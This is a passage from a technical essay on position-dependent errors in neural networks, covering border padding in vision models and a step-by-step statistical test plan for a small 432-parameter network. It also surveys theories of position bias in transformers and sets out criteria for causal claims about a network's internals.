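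The outermost ring contains 188 of the 2,304 input pixels, or about 8%. If the inner pixels were equally accurate in both cases, the error in the ring must have been roughly 30% higher than elsewhere. Better padding removed only a small part of this extra error, so its main cause was probably the lack of real data beyond the edge.

Padding matters more when filters are long relative to the input. In the sensor-signal networks of *Don't Think It Twice* (2024), padding zeros influenced more than half of the internal values after the fifth layer. Padding with real signal instead reduced a normalised error in streaming use from 18.91% to 2.60%. Edge errors can spread when a program feeds a model's output back into a simulation. In *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025), errors at the border created artificial bubbles of hot material that rose and destabilised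 the result. The researchers replaced the usual padding with separate learned filters for edges and corners.

Zero padding remains popular partly because models that use it do well on ordinary tests. According to *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), models with fixed padding score better when the training and test data come from the same source, although 1% to 3% of a network's complexity is used to detect the edge.

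### Object detection from border to centre

A detector can do worse near the border of an image even if the border does not cause its errors. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides images into a central rectangle and four rings around it, and assigns each object to the zone that contains its centre. It scores detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rewards finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them, and penalises false alarms. The table compares two detectors that both scored 40.1 overall on COCO.

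| Zone | Share of image area | GFocal | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost ring | 36% | 31.1 | 29.8 |
| Second ring | 28% | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Third ring | 20% | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Fourth ring | 12% | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| Centre | 4% | 43.8 | 45.7 |

Both detectors scored below their overall figure across 96% of the image area. This may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Each zone's score excludes predicted boxes centred in another zone, so an object near a zone boundary can count as missed even if the detector found it.

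The gap between the outermost ring and the centre varied greatly between datasets. For GFocal, it was 23 points on photographs of fruit but only 2 on photographs of safety helmets.

The gap stayed above 10 points when Zheng and colleagues compared objects of similar size, so object size did not explain it. To test the effect of position, they cut 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to one size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black canvas. The detector did no better in the central cell than in the others. Objects from the middle of the original photographs were easier to detect than objects from near the border, wherever they were placed on the canvas.

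Zheng and colleagues conclude that position barely matters and that the objects themselves differ in ways people cannot perceive. But some of the difference may be visible, because an object cut off by the frame is still cut off after being pasted onto a canvas. The experiment also provides little evidence about the outermost ring. On a canvas 600 pixels wide, an object in the middle of an outer cell is centred 100 pixels from the border, in the second ring.

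Changing the padding in the part of GFocal that makes predictions narrowed the gap between centre and border from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but only because the score fell more in the centre than at the border. Changing the training examples had a clearer effect. When Zheng and colleagues reduced the number of positive examples from the centre, the detector became better near the border than in the centre. On another dataset, they added positive examples near the border, which raised the score in the outermost ring from 34.3 to 37.6 but lowered it in the centre from 56.1 to 55.4.

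### Whole objects in a corner

*SI-Score* (2021) varied the location, size and rotation of objects pasted onto backgrounds. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) added a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in which the main object is usually near the centre and rarely in a corner. A program cut out the object and filled the hole with plausible scenery. They then pasted the object in the centre or top right corner of a 224 × 224 pixel background, using either the object's original background or a random one from another photograph.

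The table gives the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 before and after further training on equal numbers of images from all twelve combinations of size, position and background. The classifier was 80.2% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs before this training.

| Object size in pixels | Background | Centre, before | Corner, before | Centre, after | Corner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
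| 56 × 56 | Own | 45.8% | 36.7% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| 84 × 84 | Own | 62.2% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| 112 × 112 | Own | 72.4% | 70.2% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| 56 × 56 | Random | 11.8% | 6.8% | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| 84 × 84 | Random | 23.4% | 24.2% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| 112 × 112 | Random | 55.9% | 55.6% | 75.3% | 75.5% |

Moving the smallest object to the corner while keeping its own background lowered accuracy by 9 points. This drop ranged from 5 to 15 points across the five classifiers tested, compared with 0.2 to 5.7 for the largest object. Size and background mattered more than position. For ResNet-50, shrinking a central object from 112 to 56 pixels on its own background lowered accuracy by 27 points, and giving the small object a random background lowered it by another 34. If objects near the border are smaller or have less typical surroundings than central ones, a breakdown of accuracy by position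 will mostly measure those differences.

The further training nearly removed the effect of the corner, leaving a gap of at most 1.5 points. Padding did not make the corner errors unavoidable, because ResNet-50 has the same padding before and after training. A more likely cause is a shortage of training images with objects in corners. Some of the overall gain probably came from familiarity with pasted images, but that would have helped in the centre too.

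A model can be more accurate on average but less accurate on objects in the corner of an image. One version of ResNet-50 was trained with more varied alterations of its images, such as blends and erased patches. It was 80.3% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for a version trained without these alterations. But with the largest objects in the corner on random backgrounds, its accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 46.6% for the other version.

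The experiment does not show how errors change with distance from the border. Fatima and colleagues pasted the object into only one corner, which is close to two borders. In many photographs that corner would also show sky or ceiling, where the object would look out of place.

### Moving the edge without changing the object

A tester can isolate the effect of distance from the border by cropping a larger photograph at different positions. If the classifier takes images 224 pixels wide and the object is 56 pixels wide, one crop can put the object in the middle, 84 pixels from each side, and others can put it 40, 10 or 0 pixels from the right side. The object keeps the same size and shape, and the scenery is real. The surroundings still change a little, so the tester should average over many photographs and repeat the test on all four sides, because Alsallakh and colleagues found that padding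 affected each side differently.

Every crop should contain the whole object. An object half as wide as the image would be cut off if centred in Zheng and colleagues' outermost ring, so large whole objects always have their centres further in. The tester therefore has to match object sizes as well as keep the objects whole. To measure the effect of cutting separately, the tester can cover half of a centred object with matching scenery.

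If the photograph is too small for this, the tester has to add a canvas around it, which may be unfamiliar to the model. Islam and colleagues found that a network separated a pasted image from its surroundings better on a black canvas than on a white one. The tester can change the object's position while keeping the amount of canvas constant by adding an 80-pixel strip on one side and then moving the strip to the other. If accuracy drops equally in both cases compared with the original photograph, the strip is probably the cause. Repeating the test with a strip of mirrored scenery would show whether the result depends on what fills the strip.

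For language models, the equivalent is filler that the model handles well when the relevant passage is far from any edge. Near the context limit, the tester also has to confirm that the whole input reached the model. Some software drops the earliest text when an input is too long. The model then cannot answer questions about the start, which looks just like a weakness there. To rule this out, the tester can count tokens with the model's own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and leave room for the instructions and the answer.

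## The tests in order, worked on a 432-parameter network

A tester can investigate the 432-parameter network completely because running it takes little compute. Each sequence takes 2,880 multiplications, so a laptop can process a million sequences in seconds.

Neither ARC's post about the network nor the forum discussion under it breaks down the 4.7% error rate by position, order or margin. The error rates given below for this network are invented to show how the tests work, except for that overall figure and one result from the discussion.

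### Position mixed with order

The later the second-largest number appears in a sequence, the more often the largest comes before it. ARC numbers the places from 0 to 9, so when the second-largest is at place $i$, the largest comes first with probability $i/9$. A table of error rates by place therefore mixes the effect of the second-largest number's position with the effect of the two numbers' order. Order could well matter to this network, since Martin Keane, who analysed it in the forum discussion in 2026, reports that it seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on which of the two numbers comes first.

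A table by order alone has the same problem in reverse. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the second-largest is at place $i$ with probability $i/45$, and its average place is 6.3. When the largest comes after it, the average is 2.7. A network weak only at late places would therefore look weak in this table when the largest number comes first.

### A grid of ninety pairs

The remedy is to record the positions of both the largest and second-largest numbers. The second-largest can be in any of 10 positions and the largest in any of the remaining 9, which makes 90 ordered pairs, all equally common in random sequences. A grid with one row for each position of the second-largest number and one column for each position of the largest has a separate cell for every pair. The network's overall error rate is the plain average of the error rates in these 90 cells.

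To fill a cell, the tester draws ten random numbers, puts the two largest in the required places and shuffles the other eight into the remaining places. Every cell then has the same mix of values and margins, so any difference between cells comes from the arrangement or from chance.

The table below shows four invented causes that each produce an overall error rate of 4.7%. The last two columns show what a tester would see without the grid.

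| Invented cause of the errors | Weak cells | Error rate in those cells | Table by place of the second-largest | Table by order (largest first / second-largest first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest at place 9 | 9, in one row | 47% | 47% at place 9, none elsewhere | 9.4% / 0% |
| Largest at place 0 | 9, in one column | 47% | None at place 0, 5.2% at all others | 9.4% / 0% |
| Largest directly before second-largest | 9, in a diagonal line | 47% | None at place 0, 5.2% at all others | 9.4% / 0% |
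| Largest anywhere before second-largest | 45, half of the grid | 9.4% | Steady rise from 0% to 9.4% | 9.4% / 0% |

The table by order is the same in all four cases. The table by place does not distinguish the second cause from the third, and for both it makes the network look almost equally good everywhere. Each cause has a different shape in the grid.

A single bad cell holds only 1.1% of sequences, so it could account for at most 1.1 of the 4.7 points.

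### How many sequences each cell needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect any cell with an error rate of 15%, about three times the average. With 90 cells to test, some will look bad by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm, usually 5%, by the number of tests, which leaves 0.056% for each cell. The usual formula for the number of sequences per cell is

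$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 .$$

Here $p_0$ = 0.047 is the ordinary error rate and $p_1$ = 0.15 is the rate to be detected. $z_\alpha$ = 3.26 corresponds to the 0.056% risk, and $z_\beta$ = 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting the weakness (the power of the test). The formula gives 124 sequences per cell, or 133 if the tester also looks for cells with unusually few errors.

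Both figures are a little too low. The formula treats the number of errors as normally distributed, which is inaccurate when the expected number in a cell is only about six. An exact binomial calculation gives a power of 84% with 130 sequences per cell, and about 155 are needed to reach 90%. With 155 sequences, an ordinary cell has about 7 errors on average, and the tester flags any cell with 18 or more.

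The whole grid would then take about 14,000 sequences, but this network takes so little compute that the tester can run 10,000 in each cell, or 900,000 in total. That is enough to detect a rise from 4.7% to 5.7% in one cell with the same power. With samples this large, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the tester again needs to choose a minimum gap in advance. Two percentage points would be reasonable here.

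### False alarms and the whole grid

If all 90 cells had the same error rate and the tester used an uncorrected 5% threshold, about 4.5 cells would look weak by chance, with a 99% chance of at least one. The worst cell's measured error rate would also be well above its true rate. With 155 sequences per cell and a true error rate of 4.7% everywhere, the worst cell would typically have about 14 errors, a rate of 9%.

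The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, at the cost of missing some real weaknesses. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. In the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester first calculates each cell's p-value, the probability of at least that many errors if the cell were ordinary. The tester then sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

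$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05 .$$

The method flags the $k$ cells with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.01, and all the others are above 0.05. The first five thresholds are about 0.0006, 0.0011, 0.0017, 0.0022 and 0.0028, so the method flags four cells. The Bonferroni correction would flag only two, because it applies the first threshold to every cell.

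Controlling the false discovery rate suits the first search, because fresh sequences take almost no effort to generate and the tester can use them to rule out false alarms. The Bonferroni correction is better for the confirmation, when only a few hypotheses remain and the tester wants to be sure of each.

A weakness spread thinly over many cells may not show up in any of them individually. To detect it, the tester can compare the whole grid with a flat one. If $x_{ij}$ is the number of errors in a cell and $E$ is the average error rate, the statistic is

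$$X^2 = \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{(x_{ij} - nE)^2}{nE(1-E)} .$$

For a flat grid, this statistic averages about 89 and exceeds 112 5% of the time. If the true error rates varied between cells with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it would average about 169 with 10,000 sequences per cell. The test requires different random sequences in each cell, because reusing the same ten values in every cell would mean the counts were no longer independent.

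The tester should also check that the procedure can find a real weakness. One way is to copy the network and multiply the 16 output weights for place 8 by 0.9, which should usually lower the score for place 8 when it is the right answer. If this changes some answers but the grid shows no weak row at place 8, the test probably has a mistake.

### Setting the other eight numbers to zero

Keane reports that accuracy rose to 100% when he replaced every number except the largest two with zero. If that holds for all inputs, the positions and order of the largest two numbers don't cause errors by themselves, so the network's errors must involve the other eight numbers.

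This would not rule out a position effect, because the other eight numbers might interfere more when the second-largest number is in some positions than in others. The grid would then still show weak cells.

Keane does not give the number of sequences he tested, and a small test could easily miss one weak pair. For example, if the network failed a fifth of the time on one of the 90 pairs, a test of 1,000 random sequences would still have an 11% chance of containing no errors.

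A tester can check inputs with two positive numbers and eight zeros almost exhaustively, because scaling the whole input does not change the network's answer. The answer depends only on which position holds the larger number, which holds the smaller, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger. Trying 1,000 ratios between 0 and 1 for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions takes only 90,000 runs.

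The network will probably make some errors when the ratio is very close to 1, as ARC's 10-parameter network does, because training is unlikely to have balanced the weights exactly. The width of this error-prone band in each cell would show how well the network handles that pair of places on its own. If the bands are extremely thin, random test inputs would rarely fall in them, and the network's measured accuracy would round to 100%.

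### When the second-largest number is negative

Replacing numbers with zero changes the right answer if the second-largest number is negative. This happens when at most one of the ten numbers is positive. Each number is positive with probability one half, so the probability is

$$\frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%.$$

In such a sequence, the zeros are larger than the original second-largest number. The eight zeros tie for second place if the largest number is positive, or for first if all ten numbers were negative, so the altered sequence no longer has a single right answer.

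Keane does not say how he handled these cases. If he scored them against the original answers and the network got them all wrong, its accuracy could not have exceeded 98.9%. He may have left them out, or the network may still have chosen the original place. Anyone who repeats the experiment should exclude these cases and report how many there were.

These sequences are also worth testing separately, without any zeroing. Another commenter on ARC's post fitted a formula to the activity of four neurons, and it treats a negative second-largest number as zero. If the rest of the network does the same, it may have trouble telling which negative number is the second-largest. Even if the network failed on every such sequence, this would account for only 1.1 of the 4.7 points of error.

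The tester can measure the error rate on this slice by drawing random sequences and keeping only those with at most one positive number. A million draws give about 10,700 such sequences.

### Keeping three numbers

Zeroing the other eight numbers also widens the gap between the second-largest number and the next one down. In a random sequence, the three largest numbers average about 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66, so the average gap is 0.35. After zeroing, the next number down is zero, and the average gap is about 1.0. Keane's result could therefore mean that the network makes errors mainly when the third-largest number is close to the second-largest.

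The tester can check this by keeping the three largest numbers and setting the other seven to zero. If the errors come back, the third-largest number is enough to cause them. If they don't, the other seven must contribute.

A fuller version of this experiment uses a factorial design with four versions of each sequence. The third-largest number is either kept or set to zero and, independently, the seven smallest are either all kept or all set to zero. The tester uses only sequences whose third-largest number is positive, about 94.5% of the total, so that the largest three keep their order when the rest become zero. The table gives idealised predictions, assuming that Keane's result holds and that the error rate on these sequences is also 4.7%.

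| Explanation | All ten kept | Only the third-largest zeroed | Only the seven smallest zeroed | All eight zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third-largest causes the errors | 4.7% | Much lower | 4.7% | 0% |
| The seven smallest cause them | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both must be present | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either is enough | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0% |

The entry in the first row is "much lower" rather than zero because when the third-largest number disappears, the fourth-largest takes its place. The fourth-largest is on average 0.63 below the second-largest, so it will sometimes be close enough to cause the same kind of error.

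Each sequence appears in all four versions, so the tester can use a paired test, as in a position sweep. Let $b$ be the number of sequences that go from wrong to right and $c$ the number that go from right to wrong. If zeroing had no tendency to help or harm, the two should be about equal, and

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Suppose that, among 10,000 sequences with 470 errors, zeroing the third-largest number corrected 400 answers and spoiled 20. Then $z$ would be 18.5, far beyond chance. The tester should look at the 20 spoiled answers too, because they show that zeros can cause errors as well as remove them.

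Zero is an unusual input because random numbers almost never equal it exactly. Zeroing also raises the negative numbers, which make up about half of a typical sequence. To see whether this matters, the tester can shrink the other eight numbers gradually, multiplying them by 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to zero. A steady fall in the error rate would suggest that the size of these numbers matters, while a sudden drop at exactly zero would suggest that the result is peculiar to blank inputs.

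### Varying the two gaps

The gaps above and below the second-largest number lead to different mistakes. If the network fails to distinguish the second-largest number from the largest or the third-largest, it should answer with that other number's place. The tester should therefore record which wrong place the network gave. If the wrong answers were random, each of the nine wrong places would get about 11% of them.

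The tester can then change one gap at a time. To change the upper gap, the tester raises or lowers only the largest of the ten numbers. To change the lower gap, the tester raises or lowers only the third-largest, keeping it above the fourth-largest so that the ranking stays the same. The numbers keep their places in both cases, so each sequence can serve as its own comparison.

Keane's result helps test whether the upper gap matters, because zeroing leaves that gap unchanged. If errors disappear even in sequences where the largest two numbers are fairly close, a small upper gap cannot cause them by itself, except in the thin bands near an exact tie. The lower gap is therefore the better candidate. It is also smaller on average (0.35 compared with 0.54), so near-ties with the third-largest number are more common.

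Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 30% when the tester reduces the lower gap from 0.5 to 0.05, and most of the wrong answers give the third-largest number's place. That would be strong evidence for a weakness on near-ties with the third-largest number. If the error rate barely changes, the third-largest number's place may matter instead, and the tester should record it too. That makes 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 cells instead of 90. By the earlier formula, each cell needs only about a fifth more sequences, because the stricter Bonferroni threshold raises $z_\alpha$ slightly, but the total number of sequences is almost ten times as large.

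### Testing for interactions

The gaps and the places may also act together. For example, the network might confuse close numbers only when the largest comes first. To test this, the tester divides the sequences by order and by lower gap and compares the four error rates:

| Invented error rates | Wide lower gap | Narrow lower gap |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest first | 2% | 10% |
| Largest first | 4% | 20% |

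Having the largest number first adds 2 points to the error rate when the gap is wide and 10 points when it is narrow, so the interaction is 8 points. With $n$ sequences in each of the four groups, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e_1(1-e_1) + e_2(1-e_2) + e_3(1-e_3) + e_4(1-e_4)}{n}} .$$

With 1,000 sequences in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 11.4 points, which excludes zero. When the four error rates are similar, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of order, so measuring the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many sequences.

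Whether order and gap interact can depend on the scale. In this example, having the largest number first doubles the error rate at both gaps, so there is no interaction when the tester compares ratios. On that scale, the tester need not suppose that the network treats narrow gaps specially when the largest number comes first. The tester should choose the scale before looking at the results.

Testing every cell at every gap would create thousands of possible interactions. It is better to test a few that earlier results suggest, such as order with lower gap, and to correct only for those.

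### Five more training runs

A weakness that survives all these tests has been shown in only one network. To check whether it recurs, the tester can run the same grid on each of the five networks that ARC trained from other random seeds. The tester should write down the expected pattern first, because five new grids leave many chances for a coincidental match.

An exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the five networks' rankings of cells were unrelated, a given cell would have a one in 100,000 chance of being among the worst nine in all five. A looser match can also be informative. For example, if each network has one weak row but in a different place, the training method tends to produce a weak row, and chance determines which one.

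The tester can also give all the networks the same sequences and count the errors they share. If two networks each got 4.7% of the sequences wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 220 of 100,000 sequences. A much larger overlap would suggest that some sequences are hard for any network trained this way, perhaps because the margin on them is small.

The sample is only five networks, however many sequences the tester runs. If all five have the weakness, the true share among networks trained this way is probably above 55%. If none has it, the share could still be as high as 45%. Both figures are 95% bounds, calculated like the rule of three but without its large-sample approximation.

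The original network differs from the other five in its training code as well as its seed. ARC trained it before standardising the code and treats it as separate from the main collection. ARC expects its counterpart in the collection to be fairly similar but has not analysed that counterpart. If the original has a weakness that the other five lack, the older code could be the reason.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* examined how language models choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. In each of five models that differed only in their random seed, exactly one pair of attention heads was enough to carry the key information. In GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, no pair was enough and the task needed three heads. A finding that holds across several networks trained the same way may therefore not hold for a network trained differently.

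### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests and those most likely to change the plan come first.

1. Reproduce the overall accuracy on 100,000 random sequences. It should be within about 0.2 points of 95.3%, allowing for chance and rounding. If it is not, look for a mistake in loading the network, generating the inputs or scoring the answers before going further.
2. Sort the errors by the wrong place that the network chose. If most point to the third-largest number, give priority to the lower gap. If most point to the largest, give priority to the upper gap. If they are spread evenly, neither kind of confusion is a good explanation.
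3. Measure the error rate when the second-largest number is negative. If it is high, treat these sequences as a separate weakness and leave them out of the remaining tests. If it is ordinary, keep them in, except where zeroing would change the right answer.
4. Run the 90-cell grid with 10,000 sequences per cell, after checking that the procedure finds a planted fault. If the grid is flat, stop looking for an average effect of position or order and go on to the gaps. If it is uneven, find the simplest shape that fits, such as a row, a column or one half of the grid, and state it as a rule.
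5. Repeat Keane's experiment across all 90 pairs and 1,000 ratios. If some pairs fail over a wide range of ratios, those places are a weakness in themselves. If errors occur only very close to a tie, the other eight numbers must contribute to most of the network's errors.
6. Run the four versions with the third-largest number and the seven smallest kept or zeroed. If the third-largest number is enough to cause the errors, vary the lower gap next. If the seven smallest are needed, vary their size and number instead.
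7. Change each gap separately while keeping the places fixed. If errors rise sharply as a gap narrows, the network has a weakness on near-ties of that kind. If neither gap matters, extend the grid to include the place of the third-largest number.
8. Test the few interactions that the earlier results suggest. If the weakness appears only for a combination, such as a narrow lower gap with the largest number first, rewrite the rule to include both conditions. If the effects are separate, report each one.
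9. Test the final rule on fresh random sequences, using the Bonferroni correction for the number of rules. If a gap of at least two points remains after allowing for uncertainty, accept the weakness as real. If the interval includes two points, run more sequences. If it lies entirely below two points, drop the rule.
10. Test the same rule on the five seeded networks. If most of them share the weakness, look for its origin in the task or the training method. If none does, look for something particular to the original network, including its older training code.

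If no rule remains after step 9, the tester should report that the errors are scattered with respect to place, order and the two gaps, and give the smallest effect the tests could have detected.

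## From an error pattern to a claim about its internal cause

Suppose the rule that survives the ten steps is that the 432-parameter network fails more often when the second-largest number is at place 9, the last one. At least two internal faults would fit that pattern. The 16 output weights for place 9 might be slightly off, making its score too low. Or the recurrent weights might be at fault. The last number goes through only one update before the network answers, compared with ten for the first, so the network has less opportunity to compare it with the rest. Adjusting the output weights would fix the first fault but might do little about the second. The error pattern describes only the inputs on which the network fails, so identifying the internal cause requires a different kind of evidence.

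### Causes outside the learned weights

Some errors come from the software around a model, and these are the easiest to rule out. For example, truncation can cut off the end of an answer as well as the start of an input. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) trained adapters (small add-on modules) to help language models solve mathematics problems containing typos and similar noise. One training method seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. But the length limit had cut off worked solutions before the final answer, and the scoring program had treated them as empty. With an adequate limit, the same trained adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Under a tight limit, a method that only shortens answers can appear to improve accuracy.

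A tokenisation effect can look like a position effect. Many tokenisers split a word or number differently depending on whether a space comes before it, so moving a passage to the start of a text can change its tokens as well as its position. The tester can check for this by printing the tokens at both positions and comparing them. If they differ, adding the same separator before the passage in both places usually removes the difference.

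Numerical precision is harder to rule out. A computer format can store only numbers within a certain range, and a positive number too small for the format becomes zero, which is known as underflow. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, found that this happens in models that use ALiBi, a method of representing the distance between tokens. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much of its information the head passes on. ALiBi lowers the weight of distant tokens by making it proportional to

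$$e^{\,s - m d},$$

where $s$ is a score based on content, $d$ is the distance in tokens and $m$ is a fixed slope for that head. When the exponent falls to around −90, the weight becomes exactly zero. In a layer with 16 heads and the usual slopes, a token with $s = 0$ drops out after roughly 125 tokens in the steepest head and 22,000 in the flattest.

The obvious check, running the model in a more precise format, would not reveal this. Changing from the common 16-bit format bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers moves the limit only from about −92 to −103, because the two formats have nearly the same range. Tokens would still drop out, at distances about 12% greater.

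To see whether the fault matters, Schröder and colleagues trained small language models on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could retrieve a password from up to 4,096 tokens away. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect retrieval at every distance tested.

| Version of ALiBi | Password before filler, up to 2,048 tokens | Same, beyond 2,048 | Password inside a document, up to 2,048 tokens | Same, beyond 2,048 |
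|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Penalty capped before underflow | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Penalty based on the logarithm of distance | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the fault can substantially impair retrieval while having little effect on standard benchmarks. But their results for the capped version suggest that underflow itself does little harm, since capping prevents it and the scores hardly changed. A weight just above the limit is only around $10^{-40}$, so it is negligible whether or not the computer rounds it to zero. The logarithmic version also prevents underflow, but it gives distant tokens far more weight, which is a more likely reason for the jump from 0.08 to 0.77. The steep penalty is therefore a more likely cause than the rounding. A designer chose that penalty, so in either case the cause is not in the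 learned weights.

ARC's 10-parameter network also needs a precision check. Its errors come from a mismatch of about one part in 2,048, but bfloat16 is precise only to about one part in 256. Running the network in that format would hide those errors among rounding errors.

### Three explanations of position bias

If those checks find nothing, there are still competing explanations inside the model. Researchers have attributed the U-shaped position curve to the architecture before training, to the architecture of trained models, and to the demands of training.

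Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before any training. In an untrained transformer, the attention weights are nearly equal, so each token receives a plain average of itself and all earlier tokens. The first token contributes to every one of these averages, while the last contributes only to its own. Each further layer averages the averages, which compounds the advantage of early tokens. If $x$ runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, a token's influence on the last position after $H$ layers of averaging is

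$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, the influence is the same at every position in the text. With two layers, it falls from 2.3 a tenth of the way through to 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 at nine-tenths. Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. These carry the last token's information straight through and create a spike in influence at the very end.

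Chowdhury measured influence by how strongly the network's final state responds to a small change in each token. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, influence had the predicted U-shape. Removing RoPE, which Qwen2 uses to represent position, made almost no difference. Training increased the ratio of the curve's peak to its trough from about 100 to about 1,000.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe each layer $t$ of a trained model as a mixture,

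$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t .$$

Here $I$ passes each token's information on unchanged, $A_t$ moves information between tokens, and $\lambda_t$ is attention's share of the layer's output, which they measure in the model. Multiplying the mixtures for all layers gives the predicted influence of each token. Under a mild assumption about $A_t$, they prove that causal masking, which lets tokens draw only on earlier ones, moves influence towards the start of the input. Stronger residual connections and position methods that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end.

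Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The average for an earlier theory without residual connections was 62%. Strengthening or weakening attention in six models shifted influence in the direction the theory predicted in all 24 comparisons.

Chowdhury objects that the values of $\lambda_t$ come from trained models, so a good match cannot show that architecture alone is responsible. Herasimchyk and colleagues regard Chowdhury's model as a special case with uniform attention and constant mixing. An untrained ALiBi model would be a useful test. Chowdhury's proof that the position method has no effect before training covers only RoPE, although Chowdhury also criticises attempts to flatten the curve with ALiBi. ALiBi's penalty does not depend on learned weights,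 so under the structural theory it should already move influence towards the end in an untrained model.

The third explanation is that training rewards models for using some positions more than others. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to begin with its first words, and models trained to recall the last few words did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks were more accurate at the start and end of the list than in the middle. A T5 model, which can use later words when processing earlier ones, did not favour the start, so the researchers accept that architecture also matters.

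Some of this evidence concerns the order of recall rather than errors. The GPT-2 and Llama models trained only to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly, so their preference for the start appeared only in which items they recalled first. Llama 3.2 1B made almost no errors even when trained on both tasks.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, provide more direct evidence about performance. They trained eight embedding models of varied design to match questions with documents. In separate training runs, the relevant passage was always at the beginning, middle or end of the document, or its position was spread evenly. All eight models did best at whichever position their training had favoured. Balanced training reduced the relative gap between the best and worst positions by 56% to 87%, though some of the models' earlier tendencies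 persisted. The experiment does not show whether models that generate text would respond similarly.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The bias exists before training (Chowdhury) | A random network has a U-shape, with or without RoPE | Confirmed for influence in Qwen2; GPT-2, which doesn't use RoPE, also had a U-shape |
| Architectural forces compete (Herasimchyk and colleagues) | Changing the strength of attention in a trained model moves influence in a calculable direction | Right in 24 of 24 comparisons |
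| Training demands create the bias (Salvatore and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | The same architecture favours different positions after different training | Confirmed in small models trained on word lists and in eight embedding models |

All three explanations could be partly right, with architecture supplying an initial bias that training strengthens or reverses. But the first two concern influence, and neither paper establishes a link between influence and wrong answers. None of the three, as stated, predicts the dependence on filler described earlier. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points in the middle when the filler was worked solutions but none when it was unrelated prose. An architectural explanation of those errors would also have to account for the lack of any loss with prose, since the architecture was the same.

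### What a causal claim needs

Suppose the tester suspects that the output weights for place 9 cause errors in the 432-parameter network. If they are right, changing those weights should correct wrong answers. The tester could multiply all 16 weights by 1.05 and count how many wrong answers become right. This change should usually raise the score for place 9 when that is the right answer.

The same change must not do comparable damage to matched successes, which are inputs similar to the failures that the network gets right. If the overall error rate is $E$, and the intervention repairs a share $r$ of the failures and spoils a share $d$ of the successes, the new error rate is

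$$E' = (1-r)\,E + d\,(1-E).$$

With $E$ = 4.7%, an intervention that repairs 60% of the failures makes the network less accurate overall if it also turns more than 3% of the right answers wrong. Raising the score for place 9 could easily cause that many new errors by making the network choose that place too often.

The tester also needs a control component, because many failures are close calls between two answers and almost any disturbance will correct some of them. The tester should therefore change the weights for another place by the same amount and check whether this corrects as many errors.

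Finally, the claim should correctly predict results on inputs nobody has tested. If the weights for place 9 are at fault, the tester should be able to calculate how far the model's output for each new sequence will fall short of the right answer, and so which of these errors the change will correct.

Labiosa and colleagues' main experiment shows why large internal changes are not enough to identify a cause. They gave language models problems with and without noise, and measured how much the noise changed each layer's activity. They then used activation patching, which copies a layer's activity from the clean run into the noisy run, and counted how many wrong answers this corrected. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching tended to help least in the layers that had changed most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. This evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest because neighbouring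 layers behave alike, and the researchers estimate that there are effectively only three to five independent layers.

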